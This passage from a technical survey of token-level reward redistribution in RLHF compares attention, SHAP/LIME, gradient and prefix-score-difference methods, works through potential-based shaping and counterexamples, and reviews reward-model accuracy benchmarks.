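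The Bayesian optimisation in the title chooses how much weight to give SHAP, LIME, attention and the ordinary final reward. Each trial trains the policy briefly with one set of weights and records its average score on validation prompts. A statistical model of these results is then used to choose the next set. Koo and colleagues run 25 trials of 80 samples each. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained policy's response to the response from the policy before reinforcement learning, after a correction for length.

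| Source of the token rewards | Trained on human preferences about helpfulness | Trained on UltraFeedback (AI preferences) |
|---|---|---|
| None, final score only | 48.7% | 57.6% |
| Attention | 51.4% | 61.4% |
| SHAP | 54.0% | 53.8% |
| LIME | 54.4% | 59.2% |
| SHAP and LIME, optimised weights | 56.3% | 64.8% |
| SHAP, LIME and attention, optimised weights | 51.0% | 59.6% |

Attention did worse than SHAP and LIME on the first dataset and better on the second, so neither type of attribution was consistently better. The differences are also small compared with the likely noise, since the only win rate that Koo and colleagues report with a margin has one of ±4 percentage points. Adding attention to SHAP and LIME lowered both results. An ideal search could have avoided this by setting attention's weight to zero, so the drop is evidence of too few trials rather than harm from attention. Koo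 and colleagues interpret it the same way.

They also inspected one response and found that almost all their variants still gave a large share to the last token. They attribute this to the reward model having been trained through that token. One would expect this if much of the evidence is already at the final position when the model computes the score.

### Gradients in one backward pass

Gradients can approximate the effect of replacing a token at a fraction of the cost. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define a token's influence as the drop in the score $R$ when a null token, which carries no content, takes its place. If $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, the vector that represents it at the model's input, and $e_\varnothing$ that of the null token, a first-order approximation gives

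$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R^\top\, (e_i - e_\varnothing).$$

One backward pass gives the gradients for all tokens. Unlike last-layer attention, the gradient accounts for every path from the token to the score, through all layers, heads and value vectors. Its weakness is that it relies on a linear approximation of how the score changes between the two embeddings. When a response states the answer twice, the gradient can be close to zero for both statements.

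| Method | What determines a token's share | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Last-layer attention in the reward model | Almost none |
| Verma and Metcalf | Attention in a world model | Training a second transformer and running it on each labelled segment |
| Koo and colleagues | Score changes under many masks | One reward-model pass per mask, and 25 short policy runs |
| Wu and colleagues | Gradient of the score at each token | One backward pass |

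Wu and colleagues apply the method to process reward models, which score each step of a piece of reasoning and need step-level training labels. Within a step with reward $R_s$, token $i$ receives

$$R_s + \eta\, w_i\, R_s, \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|},$$

with $\eta = 0.5$. They add this to the advantage that GRPO computes from the correctness of the final answer. The absolute value discards the sign again. With a step reward of 0.8 and influences of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and the tokens receive 1.04, 0.88 and 0.88. The token that lowered the score and the one that raised it by the same amount get equal pay. This probably matters less inside a single reasoning step than across a whole response, since a short step is less likely to mix good and bad parts.

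On seven mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO averaged 48.0%. Giving every token the reward of its step raised this to 50.6%, and dividing the extra reward among tokens according to their influence raised it to 53.8%. More than half of the gain therefore came from dividing the reward within steps. The size of that effect is surprising, because the average weight in a 50-token step is 0.02, which changes a token's reward by only 1% at $\eta = 0.5$. Either the influence is concentrated on a few tokens, or small differences matter more than expected. Accuracy varied by no more than 0.6 points as $\eta$ went from 0.25 to 1.

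Wu and colleagues also tested a signed version, which raises the reward of tokens with positive influence and lowers the reward of tokens with negative influence. It scored 52.6%, below the unsigned version's 53.8%. They suspect the lower score comes from an imbalance between the positive and negative terms within a step. The result is weak evidence against signed credit, because at $\eta = 0.5$ the adjustment can never exceed half the step reward, so a harmful token in a good step still gets a smaller but positive reward.

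The choice of null token made a larger difference. A padding token gave the 53.8%, an all-zero vector 51.4%, and an end-of-turn marker 50.3%, slightly less than no redistribution. Wu and colleagues attribute the last result to the marker's association with finished responses, so that replacing a word with it adds information instead of removing it.

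## What token rewards do inside reinforcement learning

Token rewards affect the policy only through the advantages that the training algorithm computes from them. Depending on that computation, splitting a response's score among its tokens can speed up learning, change nothing, or teach the policy to prefer the worse of two responses.

### One response through PPO

In the earlier example, the response "It is Rome." scored 1.2, which Attention Based Credit split over the four tokens as 0.06, 0.06, 0.72 and 0.36. The table shows the advantages that PPO computes when the value model predicts 0.5, the average score for this prompt, before every token. Here $\lambda$ is 0.95, and there is no KL penalty.

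| Token | Final reward only: return-to-go | Final reward only: advantage | Attention shares: reward | Attention shares: return-to-go | Attention shares: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 1.20 | 0.65 |
| is | 1.20 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 1.14 | 0.62 |
| Rome | 1.20 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 0.59 |
| . | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.36 | −0.14 |

At "Rome", the policy receives 0.72 and the prediction stays at 0.5, so the prediction error is 0.72. At the full stop, it receives 0.36 but the value model predicted 0.5, so the error is −0.14. The advantage of "Rome" is $0.72 + 0.95 \times (-0.14) \approx 0.59$. If the policy receives only the final reward, the first three errors are zero, and the final error of 0.7 contributes slightly less to the advantage of each earlier token.

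The full stop gets a negative advantage, although nothing is wrong with it, because the value model predicted the final score and earlier tokens had already received most of that score. The value model's new training target at each token is its old prediction plus the advantage. At the full stop, this target is 0.36 instead of 1.2. Over many responses, the predictions shift from the expected final score to the expected reward still to come. A value model that starts as a copy of the reward model, a common choice in RLHF, therefore initially predicts the wrong quantity when the rewards are dense.

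Methods such as RLOO normally use only a response's total reward, so splitting it into token rewards that add up to the same total has no effect. To benefit from token rewards, they have to compute a separate return-to-go for each token.

### What earlier payment buys

Suppose a response of 100 tokens scores 1 and an untrained value model predicts zero everywhere. If the whole score arrives at the end, the first token's advantage is $0.95^{99}$, or about 0.006. If every token receives 0.01 instead, the first token's advantage is

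$$0.01 \times (1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots + 0.95^{99}) \approx 0.20,$$

which is 32 times as large. An even split contains no information about which tokens were good, but it still gets the score to the early tokens before it fades. It also gives the value model errors to learn from at every position from the first batch. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a method from general reinforcement learning, IRCR, that does just this and spreads the return evenly over all steps.

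An even split also reduces the variance of the return-to-go. At token 51, only half of the score is still to come, so the return-to-go has a quarter of its former variance. But the part that depends on the token's quality shrinks by half, so the signal doesn't get clearer, and the update just puts less emphasis on late tokens.

The noise falls relative to the signal only if each part of a response is rewarded for what it contributed. In the earlier example of ten sentences with independent contributions, a single reward at the end gives each sentence a return with ten times the variance of its own contribution. If each sentence is rewarded for its contribution when the policy writes it, that ratio falls to one for the last sentence and averages 5.5 over all ten. An accurate value model would remove the same noise, so this benefit is largest when the value model is poor or absent.

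### Potential-based shaping

Adding rewards along the way can change which policy is best. An agent that earns something for approaching a goal may learn to walk back and forth in front of it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace some well-known failures of this type to the form of the added reward and identify a form that is always safe. One picks any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and adds the change in it at every step:

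$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

With discounting, the discount factor multiplies the first term. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other addition, except one that only rescales the reward, can make a suboptimal policy look best in some decision process.

For text, if $\Phi$ is zero at the end of every response, the added rewards from token $t$ onwards sum to $-\Phi(s_t)$. This sum depends only on the prefix, so it shifts the value of every possible next token equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. The same freedom made token rewards unidentifiable from preferences, but here it is useful because a trainer can move rewards earlier without changing the goal.

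*Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback*, an anonymous journal submission, includes a short proof that the added rewards also can't improve an exact advantage. Shaping lowers the value of each prefix by $\Phi$, so the added rewards and the changed values cancel in the advantage $r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. Shaping would therefore have no effect if PPO had a perfect value model.

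With an imperfect value model, the effect is easy to work out from PPO's prediction error:

$$r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) = r_t + (V+\Phi)(s_{t+1}) - (V+\Phi)(s_t).$$

So PPO with shaping and a value model $V$ computes the same advantages as PPO without shaping and a value model that outputs $V + \Phi$. Wiewiora proved a similar result for algorithms that store Q-values in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. A learner that receives the shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose Q-values start from the potential. Token rewards of this form are therefore a correction to the value model. They help if $V + \Phi$ is closer than $V$ to the expected final score, and hurt if it is further away.

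The ideal potential is the expected final score. Each token's reward then equals its advantage, and the expected future reward is always zero, so the value model only has to predict zero.

### Same total, different timing

*RUDDER* (2018) justifies moving rewards in a different way. It uses an LSTM to predict an episode's return and splits the prediction into contributions from individual steps. Two decision processes are return-equivalent if they differ only in how they distribute the reward and every policy has the same expected return in both. Return-equivalent processes therefore have the same optimal policies. This holds even when rewards depend on the entire history, not just on the current state and action.

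This describes the goal, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular algorithm will reach it. When PPO computes the advantage of a token, it ignores all rewards from earlier tokens. That is normally correct, because a token can't change rewards that the policy has already received. But if the reward of an early token depends on how the response ends, later tokens can change it, and ignoring it is a mistake.

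### A potential that depends on the future

Attention Based Credit has this property, because both the attention shares and the score they multiply come from the finished response. Chan and colleagues nevertheless claim that the method is a case of potential-based shaping. Their potential is

$$\Phi(s) = r_C \sum_{j \le |s|} \alpha_j,$$

where $r_C$ is the score of the completed response, $|s|$ is the number of response tokens so far and $\alpha_j$ is the attention share of token $j$. Along one finished response, the change in this function at token $t$ is $\alpha_t r_C$, as the proof requires. But Ng and colleagues' theorem needs one potential per prefix, and here the same prefix has a different potential for every way of finishing the response.

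A small counterexample shows the damage. It is derived from the formulas, not taken from a published critique. After the same first token, the policy can end the response with either token b or token c.

| Second token | Score | Attention shares | Reward of first token | Reward of second token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1.0 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The response with b is twice as good, and its rewards add up to 1.0 as they should. But when the policy chooses the second token, only the reward still to come counts, which is 0.1 for b and 0.4 for c. If the policy picks each half the time, an accurate value model predicts 0.25 at this point. The advantages are then −0.15 for b and +0.15 for c, when they should be +0.25 and −0.25. Training moves the policy towards always writing c, and the average score falls from 0.75 to 0.5. A better value model doesn't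 help, because 0.25 is already the right prediction of the reward to come.

Chan and colleagues anticipate that the completion may vary. They define $r_C$ as the score of the response that the policy would go on to write, and note that this is unique under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. For sampling, they suggest taking expectations. Neither approach repairs the proof. Suppose the greedy choice is b. The potential after the first token is then 0.9, so genuine shaping would give c a reward of $0.5 - 0.9 = -0.4$, but the method gives it +0.4. With expectations and equal probabilities, the potential is 0.5, so genuine shaping would give b a reward of 0.5 and c a reward of 0, but the method gives them 0.1 and 0.4. Both versions of genuine shaping give b a higher reward than c, by the full difference in their scores.

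The proof concerns a formula that adds the attention rewards to the final score, which counts each response's score twice. The mixed version with the parameter $\beta$, which Chan and colleagues use in practice, corrects this and preserves each response's total as long as there is no discounting. The policy with the highest expected total is therefore still the right one, because of return equivalence rather than shaping, but PPO doesn't necessarily move towards it.

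Mixing reduces the error because part of the score still arrives at the end. For b, the reward remaining after the first token is $0.1\beta + 1.0(1-\beta) = 1 - 0.9\beta$. For c, it is $0.4\beta + 0.5(1-\beta) = 0.5 - 0.1\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Still to come with b | Still to come with c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.625 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The update favours b when $\beta$ is below 0.625 and c when it is above. That threshold is specific to these numbers, but a smaller $\beta$ means a smaller error whatever the numbers are.

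### When the error matters

The size of the error has a simple formula. Let $P$ be the sum of the rewards from the tokens before $t$. The advantage that PPO estimates with an accurate value model is

$$\hat A(s_t,a_t) = A(s_t,a_t) - \Big(\mathbb{E}[P \mid s_t,a_t] - \mathbb{E}[P \mid s_t]\Big).$$

The term in brackets measures how much the choice of $a_t$ changes the expected reward of earlier tokens. For b, the earlier reward is 0.9, which is 0.4 above the average of 0.5, so the estimate is $0.25 - 0.4 = -0.15$.

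If the tokens in a prefix receive the same total share of the score whatever comes next, the order of the possible continuations doesn't change. When that share is 40%, a response with score $R$ has $0.6R$ left for the continuation, so the better continuation still ranks higher, but by a smaller margin. The order can reverse only if the prefix's share depends on the continuation. This could be measured directly by sampling several completions of the same prefix and recording how much the prefix's share changes.

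When a response's score is split evenly across its tokens, the response's length affects how much reward is still to come after a given prefix. For example, two responses might share a 20-token prefix. If one ends at token 40 with a score of 1.0, half of its score, or 0.5, is still to come. If the other ends at token 200 with a score of 0.8, nine tenths of its score, or 0.72, is still to come, so the update favours the longer response even though it is worse. If the scores were −1.0 and −0.8 instead, the rewards to come would be −0.5 and −0.72, and the update would favour the shorter response, which is now the worse one. Attention shares probably have a similar bias, since each added token takes some attention away from the prefix.

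Including past rewards in every token's return would avoid the error, but each return would then equal the response's total, and the method would become ordinary RLHF with a final reward. A redistribution that depends on the ending can therefore influence the policy only if the algorithm drops past rewards, and dropping them causes the error. The same is true of shares from SHAP or LIME, because they also come from the finished response.

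### Sentence weights from the full response

The sentence-level model of Qiu and colleagues has the same weakness, because each sentence's weight depends on the complete response. For the policy update, they sum the weighted rewards of the current and later sentences. Suppose the first sentence raises the prefix score by 1.0, and the policy can then stop or add one of two sentences.

| After the first sentence | Weights | Response score | Reward still to come |
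|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Sentence b, which adds 0.6 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| Sentence c, which adds 0.3 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.18 |

The rewards to come rank the three options in the reverse order of their scores. Because the score is a weighted average, adding a second sentence weaker than the first lowers it, but the policy still gets a positive reward for writing that sentence. The first sentence's reward drops from 1.0 to 0.8 or 0.4, but this drop isn't counted in the rewards to come because the first sentence has already been written. This pushes the policy towards longer responses than the reward model would rank highest.

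Unlike the token rewards in Attention Based Credit, each sentence reward has its own sign. If the last sentence lowers the prefix score, its weighted reward is negative whatever the weights are, so the worst mistakes are still penalized.

The unweighted rewards in Qiu and colleagues' pseudocode avoid the problem, because a sentence's reward doesn't change after the policy has written that sentence. In the table, b would earn 0.6, c would earn 0.3 and stopping would earn 0. But the sum of these rewards is not the score that the preference loss fitted, and the same is true of the Preference Transformer's unweighted rewards.

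### Paying the change in a prefix score

*Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback* proposes a method called RED that has neither problem. It takes an ordinary response-level reward model, reads the output of its scalar head at every token and pays the differences. If $S_t$ is the output after token $t$ and $S_0$ the output for the prompt alone, the reward is

$$\tilde r_t = S_t - S_{t-1}.$$

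The token rewards in a response sum to $S_T - S_0$, the usual score minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. In the paper's example, a reward model gives 0.8 to a response confirming that Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse. The first word, "Yes", gets half of that score, and the other tokens get between −0.02 and 0.10. The method needs no retraining and no extra pass through the reward model, because scoring the response already computes the hidden states at all positions.

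In the two-continuation example, RED gives the first token a reward of $S_1 - S_0$ whichever token follows. The second token gets $1.0 - S_1$ if it is b and $0.5 - S_1$ if it is c. The reward for b is therefore always 0.5 higher than the reward for c, which is the true difference, even if $S_1$ is meaningless.

This is potential-based shaping with the prefix score as the potential. The prefix and the next token together determine both scores, so the reward $\tilde r_t$ is a function of state and action, unlike rewards based on attention shares. The paper nevertheless considers its rewards non-Markovian because $\tilde r_t$ also involves the previous state, so it brings in RUDDER's broader framework as well.

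RED rewards tokens using changes in the prefix score rather than the scores themselves, and this difference matters. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as the reward at each step without changing the optimal policy. For text, an advantage is the original reward plus the change in expected score, so using it as the reward is another case of shaping. They also show that using Q-values as rewards can lead to a suboptimal policy. For example, if two responses of 10 and 20 tokens both have an expected score of 1 at every prefix, using those scores as rewards would give totals of 10 and 20, favoring the second response only because it is longer.

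### What the prefix scores have to mean

Under RED's guarantee, poor prefix scores don't change the best policy, but they can still make training worse. The equation for PPO's prediction error shows that RED with a value model that predicts zero behaves like ordinary PPO with the prefix scores as its value model. In a 100-token response with $\lambda = 0.95$, the scores of later prefixes get 99.4% of the weight in the first token's advantage, and the next 20 prefixes alone get nearly two thirds of the total. If those scores are arbitrary, so is most of the credit for early tokens until the value model learns to cancel the scores out.

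A reward model trained only on complete responses may give any score at all to a partial one, as Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*. Their example is a model that outputs zero at every token except the last. With this model, RED would harmlessly reproduce the ordinary final reward, but partial-response scores that varied for no good reason would be worse. Standard reward models have near-chance accuracy on half-finished responses, which suggests that this is a practical concern too.

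Rashid and colleagues weren't training policies. They study a method that leaves the language model frozen and picks each next token by adding the reward of the extended prefix to the model's log-probability. But their remedy would also suit RED. They cut both responses in a preference pair to the same length $i$ and let the prefixes inherit the label:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c^{1:i}) - r(x, y_r^{1:i})\big).$$

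They train on prefixes of all lengths and pad the shorter response where necessary. They state that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two prefix scores gives the log-odds that a response starting with the first prefix beats one starting with the second. A prefix's score then depends on how responses that begin with it tend to turn out.

That result doesn't hold in general, because one score per prefix can't always represent these odds. Suppose prefix 1 ends with a score of +4 or −4, each half the time, while prefix 2 always ends at 0 and prefix 3 always at 1. Prefixes 1 and 2 beat each other half the time, so they need equal scores. But prefix 1 beats prefix 3 in 48% of comparisons, while prefix 2 beats prefix 3 in only 27%, so they also need unequal scores. Training would produce a compromise between these requirements, which may be good enough for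 shaping because the exact values don't affect RED's optimal policy.

*AutoPSV* (2024) uses a different loss that gives the model's output a more direct interpretation. For problems with a checkable answer, it trains a model to predict the final outcome from each step of a solution, using squared error. The optimal output at each step estimates the probability of reaching a correct answer from there, and the paper uses a drop in this estimate to locate the first error. Temporally coherent reward modelling applies the same idea to preferences. Using the differences between such outputs as rewards would meet both requirements, because each reward would depend only on the text so far and the potential would approximate the expected result.

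### How many samples token rewards could save

In *DPO Meets PPO*, Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) claim on theoretical grounds that token rewards have a much larger advantage than reducing noise. They consider a learner that must find the best response of $H$ tokens from a vocabulary of $A$ tokens. Each token's reward is its log-probability under a powerful language model, and a response's score is the sum of its token rewards. A learner that sees only scores has to try all $A^H$ responses. If the best response has a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$, a learner that also sees the token rewards needs at most $A^{\min(\xi+1,\,H)}$ tries.

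The learner saves tries by pruning. Log-probabilities are never positive, so the running total cannot rise as the response gets longer. Once a prefix is less probable than $A^{-\xi}$, no response that starts with it can be the best one, so the learner can rule out all of them at once. In the paper's illustration, with two tokens, three positions and $\xi = 1$, this reduces eight tries to four. With ten tokens, twenty positions and $\xi = 3$, it would reduce $10^{20}$ tries to $10^4$.

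The proposition assumes that the learner observes the true token rewards, which preferences between complete responses don't determine. It also depends on this particular split of the reward across tokens. If all of the reward were on the last token, each response would keep the same total score, but the learner would see zeros until the end and be back to $A^H$. $A^H$ is also a pessimistic figure for learning from final scores, because it assumes that the score of one response gives no information about any other, whereas a neural network generalises between similar responses.

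In their practical method, Zhong and colleagues get token rewards from DPO's log-ratios and add a response-level score at the end. A log-ratio depends only on the prefix and the next token, so later tokens don't change it. The proposition doesn't apply to this method, though, because its token rewards are estimates.

*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Chen Jia, 2025) analyses estimating token rewards from response-level preferences, where response-level reward models have the advantage instead. In this analysis, the number of comparisons needed to get within a given distance of the best policy is proportional to $d^2$ with a response-level reward model and $d^2H^3$ with a token-level one, where $d$ is the number of features and $H$ is the response length in tokens. For responses of 100 tokens, $H^3$ is a million. These are upper bounds, but the lower bounds on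 regret, the total shortfall during training, also differ by a factor of $H$.

This comparison isn't like for like either. The token-level model has a separate set of $d$ parameters for each of the $H$ positions, and its totals can be $H$ times larger. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position. The result is still a fair objection to Zhong and colleagues, because finer rewards only make learning easier if someone supplies them, and estimating them from coarse data adds its own difficulty.

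Jia and colleagues compare outcome supervision, where the data contain only the total reward of each episode, with process supervision, where they contain the reward of each step. Their main theorem is that outcome supervision needs more data by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps. The method fits step rewards that add up to the observed totals, then trains a policy on them as if they were real. A version for preferences fits the Bradley-Terry model instead and has an extra factor of $e^{2V_{\max}}$ in its error bound, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward.

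The fitted step rewards can be wrong as long as their totals are right. In most decision processes, many paths lead through the same state. If errors before that state cancel errors after it for every combination of a path in and a path out, the errors before it must be nearly equal on all paths in. The total therefore stays accurate even when a new policy combines the paths differently.

In text, each prefix has exactly one history, so this argument doesn't help, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their bound loses its advantage in this case. The bound depends on how much more often the new policy takes a given action in a given state than the policy that produced the data. For language models, the last state contains the entire response, so the ratio compares the probabilities of whole responses. If the new policy makes each of 50 tokens twice as probable, the ratio is $2^{50}$, or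 about $10^{15}$. The theorem therefore can't settle whether token rewards are worth having in RLHF. It does support the view that where step-level supervision works better in practice, the reason is probably the algorithm rather than information missing from the outcomes.

### The response as one action

*Back to Basics* (2024) takes the opposite position to all of these methods. As Zhong and colleagues summarise it, PPO is poorly suited to RLHF because the reward is given once per response and the transitions are deterministic, and simpler methods in the style of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, work better. PPO's value model estimates what will follow from an intermediate state. In text generation, the policy's sampling is the only source of uncertainty about what follows, since the environment just appends the chosen token. One can therefore treat the response as a single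 action, score it once and skip the intermediate estimates.

The drawback is noise from all the other tokens in a response. This noise is smaller when the policy already puts most of its probability on a few good continuations, as a fine-tuned language model often does, and larger for long responses that can go wrong in many places. But the update has no error from poor value predictions, arbitrary prefix scores or shares that depend on the ending. In the two-continuation example, RLOO with one sample of each response gives b an advantage of $1.0 - 0.5 = +0.5$ and c an advantage of −0.5. The first token is in both responses, so it receives both advantages, which cancel.

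## Accuracy at scoring whole responses

Methods such as RLOO use only a response's total score, so they gain from token rewards only if the total predicts preferences better than a response-level reward model's score does. The total also matters for PPO, because dividing a wrong score well among the tokens still reinforces the wrong responses. A response-level model that scores from the last token can match any weighted sum of token rewards, so any difference in accuracy has to come from how the networks learn.

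### RewardBench and best-of-N selection

The usual measure is accuracy on preference pairs held out of training. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, define it for a set $\mathcal{S}$ of pairs as

$$\text{acc}(r) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\in\mathcal{S}} \Big(\mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y_c) > r(x,y_r)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y_c) = r(x,y_r)\big]\Big),$$

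where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A model earns one point for ranking the chosen response higher and half a point for a tie, so guessing gives 50%. RewardBench applies this measure to 2,985 pairs in four categories: chat, harder chat, safety, and reasoning, which covers mathematics and code. Only the order of the two scores counts. Scores of 0.81 and 0.80 earn the same point as scores of 5 and −5, although the two models would push a policy very differently.

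In best-of-N selection, a language model writes $N$ responses to a prompt, and a judge compares the one the reward model scores highest with a reference response. This puts more weight on mistakes at the top of the ranking than pairwise accuracy does. Suppose four responses have the true order A, B, C, D. A reward model that swaps C and D and one that swaps A and B both get five of the six pairs right, but the second selects B instead of the best response, A.

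RewardBench accuracy and best-of-N selection cannot detect misplaced credit, because both use only a response's total score. If the Moon response's total stays the same, both tests give the same results whether its token rewards favour or penalise the false sentence.

### Sentence rewards with learned weights

Qiu and colleagues trained three kinds of reward model from Llama-3.1-8B on the same 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. (They describe the preference labels as human, but an AI model produced them.) The first model gives one score per response. The second adds up token rewards with equal weights, following Yang, Zhang and colleagues' work on token-level guidance. The third is their sentence-level model, which takes the change in the prefix score over each sentence and weights the changes by attention.

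The sentence-level model averaged 80.7% on RewardBench, 2.7 points above the response-level model. Most of that lead came from reasoning, where it scored 88.9%, 7.1 points above the response-level model and 4.4 above the token-level model. The token-level model beat the response-level model by 2.7 points on reasoning but had a lower average, so it must have scored more than 2.7 points lower in total over the other three categories. Length may be part of the reason, since a plain sum grows with every token that has a positive reward.

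A lead of 2.7 points is probably too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test pairs. If the four categories were equally large, the standard error would be about 0.7 points for each model's average and at most about 1 point for the difference. But Qiu and colleagues report only one accuracy per model, so it is unclear how much the result would change if they repeated the training.

### Separating the differences from the weights

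Unlike simpler designs, the sentence-level model uses changes in the prefix score instead of the prefix scores themselves, and it learns the weights instead of averaging. Qiu and colleagues also tried the other combinations of these choices. In the table, $S_i$ is the prefix score after sentence $i$, and $n$ is the number of sentences.

| Response score | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
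|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged prefix scores, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i S_i$ | 93.0 | 61.4 | 75.0 | 83.0 | 78.1 |
| Weighted prefix scores, $\sum_i w_i S_i$ | 94.7 | 59.4 | 81.5 | 83.6 | 79.8 |
| Averaged differences, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (S_i - S_{i-1})$ | 92.2 | 61.0 | 77.0 | 81.8 | 78.0 |
| Weighted differences, $\sum_i w_i (S_i - S_{i-1})$ | 95.0 | 61.8 | 77.2 | 88.9 | 80.7 |

The third row is most likely the response-level baseline under another name, which would leave averaged differences untested. Averaged differences are not a response-level score, because the average divides by the number of sentences. Yet the row is 2.7 points below the sentence-level model on average and 7.1 below it on reasoning, exactly the gaps that Qiu and colleagues give for their response-level baseline. The results of the policy listed under this variant also exactly match those of a policy trained on score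 differences from the response-level model. In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues leave the variant out of another experiment because they believe it reduces to a response-level model.

On that reading, averaging the prefix scores gained only 0.1 points over the baseline. That variant already has the sentence markers and trains the output after every sentence, so neither of these explains the 2.7-point gain. Replacing the average with learned weights added 1.7 points, nearly all of it from safety. Taking differences as well added another 0.9 points overall, with reasoning rising by 5.3 points and safety falling by 4.3. The net change could easily be noise, but the changes within the categories look too large for that.

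The gain on reasoning may come from weighting the differences between prefix scores, which lets a single bad step pull the total lower than weighting the prefix scores themselves. Suppose the prefix scores of a solution are 0 for the prompt, 2.0 after a sound step and 0.5 after a wrong one. A weighted average of the scores after the two steps must lie between 0.5 and 2.0. The differences are +2.0 and −1.5, so their weighted average can fall close to −1.5 if the wrong step gets nearly all the attention. That suits problems where one error ruins the answer, but Qiu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

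### The best-of-N curves

To test best-of-N selection, Qiu and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each prompt from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used each reward model to select one from the first 2, 4, 8, 16 or all 32. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, they compared the selected response with Llama's greedy-decoded response. The sentence-level model had the highest win rates on both AlpacaEval (805 prompts) and Arena-Hard (500 prompts). At $N = 32$, it led the other two reward models by 7% on AlpacaEval. The reward models ranked in the same order when GPT-4o was the judge.

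If that 7% means percentage points, it is nearly three times the standard error expected from 805 prompts. But the smaller sets are subsets of the same 32 responses, so the points along each curve don't confirm the result independently. Both judges also tend to favour longer responses, and Qiu and colleagues mention no correction for length in these comparisons.

### Attention against the last token

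The sentence-level result doesn't settle the question for tokens, because its units are sentences and its rewards are differences of prefix scores.

No published comparison seems to give accuracies for attention-weighted token rewards and a last-token head trained from the same model on the same data. The closest is a report by Qiu and colleagues that their early attempt with the Preference Transformer's objective failed, but they give no figures.

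Experiments on pooling come close. Pooling means combining the hidden states of many tokens into one vector before a head turns it into a score. If the head is linear, with weights $u$, the order of the two operations doesn't matter:

$$\sum_t w_t\,(u^\top h_t) = u^\top \Big(\sum_t w_t h_t\Big).$$

When a linear head computes the token rewards, their attention-weighted sum equals the same head's output on the attention-pooled hidden states. A test of attention pooling with a linear head would therefore also test attention-weighted token rewards. With a nonlinear head, the two scores differ, and the score from the pooled states no longer splits neatly into one reward per token.

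The closest measurement, from *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026), uses a nonlinear head. *AdaJudge* trained reward models on about 40,500 human preference pairs and tested them on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two collections of difficult pairs. In one comparison, the models all added small transformer blocks to Qwen3-4B and differed only in pooling. Attention pooling reached 69.5% on RM-Bench and 65.1% on JudgeBench, against 67.4% and 64.3% for mean pooling. Compared with last-token pooling, attention pooling did better on RM-Bench's mathematics questions (68.0% against 65.0%) and worse on its safety questions (81.4% against 84.7%).

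Attention pooling raised accuracy in one category and lowered it by about as much in another. Other design choices matter just as much. A simpler Qwen3-4B model with mean pooling and no added blocks scored 69.4% on RM-Bench, level with the larger network that used attention pooling.

AdaJudge mixes last-token, mean and attention pooling, and a small network sets the proportions for each input. It scored 70.8% on RM-Bench and 66.0% on JudgeBench, higher than attention pooling alone. But its learned proportions don't reliably show which pooling works best. On safety questions the network shifted weight towards mean pooling, even though mean pooling alone had the lowest safety accuracy of the three, at 77.0%. A penalty in the training loss also discourages the network from relying on a single kind of pooling.

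Neither last-token pooling nor plain mean pooling is consistently more accurate. In the models without added blocks, Miao and colleagues found mean pooling 3.3 points worse on RM-Bench with Phi-3.5-mini, 1.8 points better with Qwen3-4B and level with Qwen3-8B. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model for text, images and video that processes all the candidate responses in one pass. It averaged 64.8% with last-token pooling and 64.6% with mean pooling.

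Two other experiments favoured the last token more clearly, but something other than the pooling rule probably explains both results. In *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023), a LLaMA reward model was most accurate when it used the last word token, ahead of mean pooling, maximum pooling and an end-of-sentence marker placed one position later. That marker was not in LLaMA's pretraining data, so the model's hidden state there was probably poor. This suggests that the choice of which final token to score from can matter as much as the choice between using one token and averaging.

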